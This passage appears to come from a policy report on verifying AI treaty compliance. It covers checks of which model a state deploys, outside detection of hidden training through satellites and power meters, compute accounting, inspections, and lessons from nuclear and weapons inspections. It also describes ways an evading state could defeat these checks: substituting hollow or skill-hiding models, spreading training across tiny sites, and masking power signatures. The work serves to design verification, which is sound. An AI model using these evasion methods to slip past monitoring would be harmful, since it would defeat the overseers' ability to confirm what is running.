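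Even a valid proof could mislead State B. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps the architecture of a large model but chooses weights that make it behave like a much smaller one. The proof still passes because the provider did run the committed weights. State A could submit such a model, which would fail every question about weapons because it would do badly on questions about any subject. State B should therefore also test the model's general knowledge and require it to do about as well as the online service.

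The software is also immature. In the modified version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues used, a proof still passed after they changed the weights, because the code did not tie the proof to the weights' values. They call this a limitation of the code. A state relying on that code could not have proved which model it ran. In the systems they measured, the proof is for a version of the model converted to whole numbers, which may answer slightly differently from the version in use.

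*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still describes zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models. It proposes building the check on private inference, in which the provider runs a model on a question it can't read. Given such a system, the check adds only a few tokens of computation. This would suit State B because its questions would stay secret, but the two states would first need a private system fast enough for State A's model.

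### Questions to the deployed service

A test in a guarded room doesn't show which model State A's customers get. To check that, State B can send prompts to the online service and compare the replies with those of the tested model. The comparison should run on the trusted cluster, so that State B never takes the tested model's replies away.

An honest service won't always give the same replies as the reference copy. Models choose partly at random between likely next tokens, and chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Real chips keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers varies with how busy they are. A tiny difference in a total can change which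 of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

A method called DiFR, short for divergence from reference, deals with both problems. The service must use a known random seed. The verifier feeds the service's reply into the reference copy one token at a time and checks whether the copy would have chosen the same next token with that seed, so one mismatch doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. In tests published in 2025, about 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model from a version compressed to four bits.

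Suppose an honest service matches the reference on 98 percent of tokens and a different model matches it on 80 percent. Over 300 tokens, the honest service would match about 294 times and the other model about 240 times. A pass mark of 280 would separate them almost every time. These percentages are invented, and the two sides would have to measure the real ones on their own chips.

Engineers are now trying this on real hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a rack of H200s that combines DiFR with taps on the network cables. The company hopes such systems could check, among other things, that the model running on certain chips has passed agreed tests, while keeping the weights and test questions secret. Amodo sells engineering in this field and has not reported results from its pilot, so the pilot is not yet evidence that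 the approach works. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

Questions to the service are cheap and need no new hardware, but they work only if State A can't recognise them. If State A sent a random 1 percent of its traffic to the forbidden model, at least one of about 300 queries would probably reach it. But State A would be more careful, and could give the tested model to any customer it suspected of working for State B while keeping the forbidden one for its own staff. State B should therefore buy access through many ordinary customers, though it would still learn nothing about a model that only the armed forces can use.

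### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What State B has to trust | Readiness in December 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted cluster | Servers that State A may have tampered with before delivery | The parts exist, but the two sides would have to agree on a design | $2.5 million for servers, plus guards |
| Enclave in State A's data centre | The chip's maker, and State A's inability to extract a key | On sale, but weak against a state | A small loss of speed |
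| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software | Research prototypes | Days of computing for short answers, months for long ones |
| Questions to the service | State A's inability to recognise the questions | Usable now, with DiFR still in trials | The price of the queries |

Opinions differ on how soon states could rely on these methods. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, some with existing hardware and others with major investment. David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. He says he isn't an expert, but he makes a good practical point that without these tools, a treaty would probably have to shut data centres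 down and rely on inspectors and satellites. The tools would therefore mainly benefit states that want to keep their data centres running.

State A and State B should probably start with a trusted cluster, because it uses ordinary software and both sides can understand what it does. The inspector would then send questions to the service to check that State A uses the model it submitted. A zero-knowledge proof could later replace some visits to the guarded room, for example after a small update to the model.

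### From commitment to verdict

The table follows State A's replacement model through such a procedure. The last column shows how State A might get a different model past each step.

| Step | What the two sides do | How a different model could get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commit | State A hands over hashes of its data, code and checkpoints during training, and of the final weights | State A commits to a harmless substitute from the start |
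| 2. Check the origin | The verifier reruns some segments of the training, always including the first and the last | State A really trains the substitute and keeps another model elsewhere |
| 3. Agree on the test | Both sides approve the program and the pass mark, and State B hands over a hash of its questions | A hollow model passes if the test covers only the forbidden skill |
| 4. Load the weights | The trusted cluster hashes the file and compares it with the commitment | Only a file that State A committed to in step 1 can pass |
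| 5. Run the test | The cluster asks the questions, tries to restore the skill, and reports yes or no | A dangerous model hides its skill well enough to survive fine-tuning |
| 6. Check the service | State B brings the service's replies to the cluster, which compares them with the tested model's | State A recognises State B's queries and answers them with the tested model |
| 7. Clean up | Both sides lock the encrypted weights away for a retest and erase the servers | State A could swap the locked copy if State B did not guard it too |

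State A has to commit to the weights before it learns anything about the questions, and State B has to commit to the questions before the test, so that neither can later change what it committed to. If the hashes in step 4 don't match, the test should stop. State A might have brought the wrong file by mistake, so it should get a day to produce the right one. After that, State B could treat the missing file as a refusal to cooperate.

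A failure in step 5 should lead to the retest with new questions. If the model fails again, State A has to take it out of use and train another. A mismatch in step 6 has more innocent explanations, since companies often update their models. State A should hand over a new hash before each update, and a mismatch without a new hash would be a reason to investigate.

For a model that only the armed forces use, step 6 needs a different check. The verifier could pick one of State A's servers at random, and guards from both sides could take its encrypted drive to the trusted cluster for hashing. State A would have to let inspectors near a military site, but would not have to let them read anything there.

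The most serious gap is in step 2. If State A honestly trains a harmless model and commits to it, that model will correctly pass every later step, but State A could still be using another one. Training the harmless model would at least occupy its 1,000 remaining chips for two weeks, so State A would need chips outside the agreement to train a second model at the same time. It wouldn't need to train one if it had kept a hidden copy of the forbidden model, which could run on a single chip.

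The engineers who use State A's real model may be the best source for discovering a substitute, because they would know that the inspectors had tested a different model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as a verification mechanism, alongside software and hardware, so that employees can credibly confirm or dispute their employers' claims. The verdict should also give the model's hash and the date of the test, so that State A can't present a pass for one file as clearance for everything it runs.

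## Verifying a cluster that the inspector may not enter

Suppose State A also has a military data centre that draws 100 megawatts. State A has declared that the site only runs finished models for its armed forces. State B suspects that State A is training models there, and State A refuses to let inspectors in.

State B can usually tell from outside whether such a site is operating, but it is much harder to tell what the computers there are doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concludes that methods that do not need the other state's cooperation are of limited use here, because no state can reliably learn in detail what another state's computers are doing.

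### Signs that the site is running

The inspector can use satellite images without State A's permission. Large AI data centres require a lot of cooling, and their chillers and cooling towers usually stand in the open. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, explains that it measures this equipment to estimate a site's power. In September 2026, its *Google Omaha* estimated that one site in Nebraska had 237 megawatts of computing equipment, equal to about 199,000 H100s. It listed Google DeepMind as the user but marked this "speculative". Epoch AI also used regulatory filings for the power estimate, and State A's army would not publish such filings.

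Ordinary images show how much power a site could use, but thermal images are needed to show whether it is giving off heat at that moment. *Space.com*'s *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* includes a thermal image, at 3.5-metre resolution, of the heat escaping from a 700-megawatt mine. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery Detection and Monitoring Nuclear Weapons Early Approaches* describes an exercise in which analysts used such images to conclude that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating again.

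State B can combine these images with other sources:

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Buildings, cooling equipment and rough maximum power | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Thermal images | Whether the site is giving off heat | Activity between satellite passes |
| Electricity records | Consumption over time | Power from private generators |
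| Chip sales | How many chips State A could own | Where smuggled chips went |
| Construction and supplier records | Orders for chillers, transformers and extra halls | Work by military builders |
| Network traffic | How much data enters and leaves | The content, if State A encrypts it |
| Intelligence | Possibly anything, including orders and plans | Whether other states will believe it |

Electricity records can hint at the type of work a cluster is doing. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training draws steady power from hour to hour, like an industrial load, while inference varies with users' requests. A flat load at State A's site would therefore be suspicious, but State A could claim that its models were translating a long queue of documents. It could also slow a training run at night to imitate the drop in requests when users sleep.

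Network traffic is similarly ambiguous. A site that serves many users exchanges data with them all day, while an isolated training run needs little outside contact, but State A could add dummy traffic to make a training run look like a busy service.

State B's best outside evidence may come from human sources and from its national technical means (its own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing). These might uncover an order to start a forbidden run, but Baker and colleagues note that third parties would find such evidence harder to verify. State B may also refuse to reveal how it got the evidence.

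### Sites too small to find from above

State A could avoid the dispute by training at a site that State B doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be before outside methods stop working. The last column of the table adds the time each site would need to reach the 1e24 FLOP cap at 40 percent of peak speed.

| H100s | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach the cap |
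|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

The 10-megawatt boundary is based on one test of an image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the result also depends on nobody hiding the sites. If State A built underground or disguised the cooling, Koopmanschap and Barten think State B could not rule out a hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

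Tracking chips is therefore more promising than searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour it because few companies make the chips and because developers can spread one training run over many sites. But the records are incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million untraced. One percent of those would be enough for another cluster of 10,000 chips.

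State A might also divide its chips among many small sites and connect them over the internet. Each site could stay below the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft, and if inspectors found one, State A could deny that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates this tactic by extrapolating from published experiments. MIRI concluded that limiting each site's memory as well as its computing power would force the evader to use five times as many sites.

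A secret network for training a leading model would then need tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to visit each site, and any technician might report it. Inspectors who found one site might also trace its connections to others, although State A could disguise the traffic. MIRI considers such a network highly unlikely to stay secret.

That conclusion is less reassuring for a run just above the cap. A thousand H100s would fit in 63 sites of 16 chips. Even if the slow connections between sites halved the chips' speed, the chips would reach 1e24 FLOP in about two months, and a small, loyal crew could maintain them.

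### What the power supply shows about the work

At a known site, a fast power meter can reveal more than hourly electricity records do. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to the power supply of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier could tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. State B would need access to the servers to attach such a probe.

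A slower meter on the cable that supplies the whole building might be enough to detect a large training run. In ordinary training, thousands of chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, but its rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, which makes it harder to detect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar that follows the rhythm as it changes.

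In tests on simulated power data, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, when the operator wasn't trying to hide them. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Most billing meters are far too slow.

The operator's best defence was to vary the amount of work in each training step. In its strongest form, this hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small experiments, training with this evasion also needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same quality. If that held at State A's scale, its 5e24 FLOP run would need between 9.7e24 and 1.8e25 FLOP.

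This is promising for State B, because a strong training rhythm would contradict State A's declaration that the site only does inference. But nobody has yet shown that the method works on a real data centre. In the main tests, training made up 90 percent of the site's computing load, and in the attempts to hide it among other work, it still made up at least 20 percent. A run on 5 percent of State A's chips would produce a much fainter signal, and a large enough battery between the meter and the chips could erase the signal completely. Some other kinds of work also have a regular cycle, so State B would need to investigate a detection before accusing State A.

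### Compute accounting and its error

Compute accounting asks whether declared work adds up to everything the cluster could have done. The basic calculation is:

possible FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The verifier checks the declared jobs by re-running them on a trusted cluster, then subtracts their FLOP. The remainder is computing that State A has not explained.

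State B can estimate the number of chips from the site's power. At full load, an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts. Cooling adds roughly a tenth, bringing the total to 1.4 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 71,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, they could perform 7.3e25 FLOP in 30 days. If State A accounted for 7e25 FLOP, the unexplained 3e24 FLOP would still be three times the cap.

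The power estimate is also uncertain. An error of 5 percent on 100 megawatts is 5 megawatts, enough for about 3,600 chips. Those chips could reach the cap in about eight days:

| Error in the power estimate | Power State A could hide | H100s it could run | Time to reach 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 megawatts | 7,100 | 4 days |
| 5 percent | 5 megawatts | 3,600 | 8 days |
| 1 percent | 1 megawatt | 710 | 6 weeks |
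| 0.1 percent | 100 kilowatts | 71 | 13 months |

The result also depends on cooling. Epoch AI says that a whole site typically uses about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment. At that ratio, 5 megawatts would supply only about 3,000 chips, which would need almost ten days.

Uncertainty about utilisation can be much worse. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work, hardware and software. Suppose State A declares enough inference to occupy every chip at 30 percent utilisation. If its engineers can reach 40 percent, they can finish that work on three quarters of the chips. Even if State B knew the site's power use exactly, State A could use the other 18,000 chips for a forbidden run that would cross the cap in less than two days.

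Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to narrow this gap. The verifier could assume that State A works as efficiently as possible and count any extra chip-hours as unexplained. In the example above, State A would have to explain a quarter of the month's chip-hours. This would catch the hidden run, but it would also raise suspicion about an honest operator with slow software. The verifier could offer such an operator engineering help. However, some inefficiency is deliberate. For example, a military service may keep chips idle to respond quickly in an emergency.

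A second way is to estimate the number of operations from the energy the chips use. This is difficult in training because developers often repeat calculations to save memory. State A could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the chips for something else. The agreement would have to limit how much repetition State A may claim.

The verifier could also run the declared jobs on similar chips and compare their power pattern with the site's detailed power readings. State A might find a way to finish a declared job in fewer hours while still imitating its expected pattern, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to test whether this is possible.

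Power data is more useful for confirming a shutdown. If the site's consumption falls from 100 megawatts to 2, State A could have at most about 1,400 chips running, even if it used no power for lights or security. Those chips would need about three weeks to reach the cap. State B should also look for heat from the buildings, because State A could keep chips running on generators that bypass the meter. At an open site, inspectors would use seals and meters inside the building, which could detect even a much smaller number of running chips. From outside, State B can confirm that a large site has mostly stopped but can't rule out a small forbidden run.

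### Sensors, covers and inspectors from a third state

State A might accept checks that reveal less than a full inspection, such as a power meter on the incoming cable and a recorder on the fibre-optic lines, both installed at the edge of the site. State A would worry that these devices contained spying equipment, and State B would worry that State A had tampered with them.

Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design and check how each device is made. State A could take apart a random sample to look for hidden parts. State B could put the devices in cases that would reveal tampering, and its inspectors could read the records on site under State A's supervision. Nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way.

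Even an accurate meter could reveal military information, since a sudden rise in power might show that an operation was being prepared. The meter could therefore analyse its readings itself and report once a day only whether it had found a training rhythm. The method of Kimpson and colleagues would suit this arrangement, but the two states would have to set the alarm threshold carefully. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording, a compliant site would produce about three false alarms a day.

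More sensors inside the site would reduce the error. Measuring every rack at State A's site would take about 2,200 meters, assuming four servers to a rack. State A's electricians could install them while inspectors watched on camera.

State A might also allow managed access, in which inspectors enter but the host limits what they see, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. One of the convention's methods lets inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random. State A could cover screens, labels and unrelated equipment, then let inspectors choose which halls to visit. It should leave the cables between servers uncovered, because fast links across a whole hall would be hard to explain at a site that only does inference.

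Random visits have to cover much of a site to have a good chance of finding a small cluster. Suppose the site has 40 halls and the forbidden run occupies two of them. Inspectors who picked five halls at random would have a 24 percent chance of entering at least one of the two. With 20 halls, the chance would rise to 76 percent. State A would also have to keep the other halls closed during the visit. Otherwise, it could rearrange the cables in a hall before inspectors reached it.

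If State A objects mainly to State B's inspectors, citizens of a third state could inspect the cluster instead. Baker and colleagues expect that a state would more readily trust such inspectors not to steal secrets. However, a third party might take longer to organise and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. State B could share intelligence with the inspectors to tell them where to look. Alternatively, State B's own verification office could employ people from third states to conduct interviews, but State B would still be in charge, so State A might see little difference.

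### What employees can reveal

State A can refuse entry and still let its employees speak to the verifier. Employees who work on a forbidden run know what the chips are doing, which images taken from outside the cluster cannot show.

Baker and colleagues suggest that State A should regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier has secured. A telephone hotline would not be enough, because State A can monitor phones and computers. All visits would be the same length, so State A could not identify a whistleblower by how long they talked. Both sides would agree in advance on what the employees could discuss.

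Employees may not realise that their work breaks the agreement. The verifier could therefore let them compare State A's declaration with what they know. An engineer might read the declaration on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's guards could see. She could then report, without handing over any code, that the declared job differed from the one she had worked on.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. Real employees don't decide independently, however, and a well-publicised arrest, for example, could frighten all of them into silence.

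Offering whistleblowers money and protection abroad could encourage more reports. According to Baker and colleagues, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. To discourage made-up reports, an AI agreement could pay only after other evidence confirmed a report. These incentives would do little to expose a small team of loyal officers, particularly if AI systems did most of the engineering.

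Interviews can also produce leads from people who don't intend to report anything. State B could ask two technicians separately when a hall opened or how often its cables were changed. Contradictory answers would justify further questions but would not prove a breach, since honest people also misremember such details.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea faced a similar request after it opened its nuclear programme to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency took samples from equipment at Yongbyon, the main nuclear site. Plutonium decays into other elements at a known rate, so laboratories could estimate when it had been separated. The results indicated several operations between 1989 and 1991 instead of one.

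American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that appeared to store nuclear waste. Samples of the waste could have helped inspectors estimate how much plutonium North Korea had really made. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both sites, which North Korea's safeguards agreement allowed. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. In March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

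On 1 April 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The board found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no plutonium to weapons, but it did not claim to have proved a diversion.

This distinction would be useful in an AI agreement. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusal a procedural violation, or treat it as a sign that the suspected violation took place. A procedural violation is easier to establish, because State B would only have to show that it made a valid request and that State A refused. That might justify sanctions or a pause, but State B should need stronger grounds to demand that State A delete a model, since it can't yet say that the model exists.

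The finding against North Korea was persuasive because physical evidence contradicted its declaration and the agency asked for access to two specific places. Suspicion alone would be a weaker basis for a finding. If any refusal counted as proof, State B could request access to State A's most secret bases and gain either intelligence or a finding of breach.

An AI agreement could guard against this by requiring the following steps:

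1. State B presents specific evidence against a declaration, such as a training rhythm at an inference site or chip purchases missing from the register.
2. The verifier limits its request to that site and question.
3. State A can choose a less intrusive check, such as boundary sensors or inspectors from a third state.
4. If it rejects every check, it must power the site off and let the verifier confirm this until they settle the dispute.
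5. If it also refuses to power off, it commits a procedural breach, and the council may presume the suspected violation unless State A produces evidence against it.

As with the request for an inspection, State A should have no vote on that finding.

Such a rule would still not get inspectors inside. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993 and agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme, but the agency never carried out the special inspection.

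### Secrets that State A may lawfully keep

State A can object that refusing an inspection is poor evidence of guilt, because a state that had never broken the agreement would also protect its military data centres. State A may use the site to process intelligence or plan the defence of its cities. Even an inspector who learned nothing about AI training might see where the power enters the building, which would be valuable information in a war. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls this problem the transparency-security tradeoff and considers it the central political challenge for some agreements.

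State B can reply that it doesn't need to know what the army computes, only whether the site is training a forbidden model. State A can keep its files secret and still accept a meter or an inspector from another country. It may also keep its smallest clusters outside the agreement. If State A rejects every alternative, its need for secrecy is a weaker explanation for the refusal.

The strength of this reply depends on the alternatives available. In 2025 the Oxford Martin group judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Until both sides have tested the sensors, State A may have honest reasons to distrust them. Powering the site off is already possible, but State A could hardly accept that during a military crisis. The council should therefore hear State A's reasons before presuming a violation, and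 treat an offer of partial access more favourably than a flat refusal.

States can prevent some of these disputes by keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, as the Oxford Martin group recommends. State A could build its next large cluster outside its military bases, so that inspectors could visit it without seeing anything else. For the cluster it already has inside a base, it would have to move the chips or accept a meter on the cable.

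## Verifying items destroyed or lost before anyone inspected them

State A might answer the first inquiry by saying that nothing is left to inspect. Suppose it claims that the run stopped after 64 hours, at 9.1e23 FLOP, just below the cap, and that its engineers then deleted the weights and sent 500 faulty chips to a shredding firm before State B asked any questions. The verifier has to work out from records and physical remains what State A had and what happened to it. Weapons inspectors have attempted this in Iraq, South Africa and Iran, with very different results.

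### Iraq's missing anthrax

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq held some of them back, then destroyed them that summer without telling the inspectors. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) records Iraq's explanation that the weapons would "complicate matters and prolong the process". UNMOVIC succeeded the first UN body to inspect Iraq's weapons, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), whose inspections ended in 1998.

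The inspectors did best with objects they could dig up and count. Iraq said it had destroyed 85 missiles, and UNSCOM identified engine remains from 83. Iraq also said it had blown up 157 bombs containing biological agents at the Al Aziziyah airfield. Iraqi crews reopened the pits in early 2003, and the remains found then and earlier accounted for 128 bombs.

Liquids were much harder to verify. Iraq said it had disposed of about 8,500 litres of anthrax and 1.5 tonnes of the nerve agent VX. Inspectors could find traces in soil samples but could not reliably tell how much Iraq had poured away. They therefore also estimated how much Iraq could have made from its supplies. For example, Iraq had left about 650 kilograms of imported growth medium out of a declaration, enough for roughly 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. This estimate did not show that Iraq had produced any more. In March 2003,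 UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003) reported that Iraq would soon propose its own way to verify the quantities.

Iraq claimed that most of the relevant documents were gone too. In July 1995 it admitted for the first time that it had produced biological agents on a large scale. The next month Hussein Kamal, the general who had ordered the destruction, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then handed over boxes of weapons papers from his chicken farm. UNSCOM learned a great deal from the papers, but their appearance also made it harder to believe Iraq about other missing records.

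Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that interviews might provide evidence where authentic documents did not exist. Iraq had named many people who took part in the destruction, but UN News reported that inspectors had struggled to interview anyone without a tape recorder or an Iraqi witness present. According to UN News' *3 more Iraqi missiles destroyed under UN supervision*, inspectors had held ten private interviews since 28 February, including one with a man who had helped destroy chemical ingredients. Another five people had insisted on a condition that ruled out a private interview.

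Blix said the main remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", according to Scoop's *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain*. The American-led invasion began less than two weeks later.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the country and reported in 2004. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that production had resumed. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons, though the group could not document complete destruction. Rihab Taha, who had led the anthrax work, told the group that her staff had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and had been afraid to admit it. Troops also found several thousand chemical munitions from before 1991, so Iraq's accounts had been incomplete even without a new weapons programme.

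An AI verifier should keep "unaccounted for" separate from "hidden" in its findings. State A may be unable to explain a missing checkpoint because an engineer is staying silent to protect herself, and the verifier could not tell her silence from a deliberate cover-up by the state.

### South Africa's uranium balance

South Africa built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh, then secretly dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993, a day after staff finished destroying most of its classified documents. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared that an earlier disclosure would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

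The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had begun checking the country's uranium in November 1991. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how it tested whether the declared stock was complete. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that South Africa used in its bombs. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into an enriched product and depleted uranium, but it doesn't create or destroy uranium-235. The amounts going in and coming out therefore have to balance:

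F × f = P × p + D × d + losses

F, P and D are the weights of the feed, product and depleted uranium, and f, p and d are the shares of uranium-235 in each.

Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 711 kilograms of uranium-235. Its operator declares that it produced 500 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which contains 450 kilograms of uranium-235. The depleted uranium should contain the other 261 kilograms, less any losses. If it contains much less, the operator may have hidden some of the enriched uranium. But with 99.5 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of only 0.025 percentage points in measuring its uranium-235 concentration would shift the balance by 25 kilograms, which is about the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

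The IAEA found an apparent discrepancy in the real plant's uranium balance. The plant's managers had measured the valuable enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for checking measurements of the depleted uranium, which they considered almost worthless. The inspectors asked for more records, including the plant's accounts and its electricity use since 1980. They checked a random selection of the records and looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated. Some records went back to the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require operators to keep them for only five years.

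The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that further records of shutdowns and operating periods greatly reduced the discrepancy. Separately, the inspectors used operating records and technical reports on chemical losses to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, and found the estimate consistent with South Africa's declaration. The balance at a second plant, which made low-enriched uranium, took longer to resolve. The Belfer Center notes that work on it continued after September 1993.

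The records of the bombs were less complete. Inspectors audited transfers of weapons-grade uranium between the Atomic Energy Corporation and the state arms company, and concluded that all of it had been returned. They also compared handwritten dismantling lists with logbooks from the bombs' construction, and matched identification numbers on the surviving parts. South Africa had no dismantling records for its first device or for the natural and depleted uranium it had used in experimental devices. These gaps mattered less because the weapons-grade uranium was accounted for.

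The IAEA's first visits also missed South Africa's preparations for a nuclear test. In 1992 inspectors went to a military site in the Kalahari Desert and found no evidence of nuclear testing. A year later they learned that South Africa had dug two test shafts there in the 1970s and then abandoned the site without conducting a test.

### Iran's unverified uranium

Iran's case concerns material that inspectors had already measured. The IAEA inspected Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed several of them. Further attacks followed in 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had still not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Inspectors have visited some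 undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power plant in September 2026.

The missing information covers 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In its report of 13 November, the IAEA says it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". This finding is narrower than an accusation that Iran has diverted uranium to weapons.

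The IAEA calls this problem a loss of "continuity of knowledge", which The Korea Times (2026) explains as losing track of material after too long without oversight. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month. Satellite images have shown regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran stored enriched material, but the IAEA cannot tell what, if anything, the vehicles are carrying. *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a similar IAEA warning about activity at Natanz and Fordow, two other bombed sites.

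Inspectors have no starting figure for a newer enrichment plant in Isfahan. They had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that day. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

If Iran readmits inspectors, they can measure whatever uranium they find, but some other losses are permanent. The IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making after Iran removed monitoring equipment in 2022, and says it cannot restore that knowledge (IAEA 2025). Similarly, AI inspectors returning after a long absence could count State A's chips again, but might never learn what the chips had computed in the meantime. In 17 months, 1,000 unmonitored H100s could train 17 models at the cap, one after another.

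Iran must submit a special report on the location and status of its nuclear material after events such as attacks or earthquakes, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. An AI agreement could require a similar report from State A after a fire or an attack on a data centre. But Iran has not resumed normal cooperation, even after UN sanctions returned, and says that American threats prevent it from doing so.

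A state that expects another attack also has a reason to hide whatever survived the last one. This is a problem for MIRI's draft treaties, which allow military strikes as a last resort. Bombing State A's data centre might destroy most of the chips but leave the verifier unable to count the rest. The agreement should require a new inventory after any strike, though State A might refuse to provide one for the same reasons as Iran.

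### Why South Africa's account was easier to check

South Africa destroyed its bomb designs but kept the records needed to trace its uranium. Operators had written most of these records years earlier to run the plant and control its finances. To hide a significant amount of enriched uranium, South Africa would have had to alter thousands of entries and make them agree with the electricity data. Iraq had fewer documents, and some of the most useful ones appeared only after a defection.

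According to the Arms Control Association, UNSCOM had much more difficulty with Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programmes than the IAEA had with the nuclear programme. One likely reason is that inspectors can check whether the amounts of nuclear material produced, used and remaining add up, whereas anthrax can be regrown from a small sample. Model weights are like anthrax because one hidden copy is enough to replace every copy State A deleted.

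South African officials let inspectors speak to the main people involved and visit every facility they asked to see. Iraqi scientists had reason to fear their government, so true answers were hard to get. UNMOVIC wanted to interview some of them abroad.

Motive is weaker evidence because outsiders have to guess at it. South Africa had abandoned its bombs and wanted other countries to accept it as a non-nuclear state, so hiding one would have worked against that goal. Yet it concealed its old programme for two years. Iraq wanted relief from sanctions, but the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to fear that he still had weapons. A verifier therefore shouldn't accept a plausible motive in place of missing records.

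### Counting chips after the shredder

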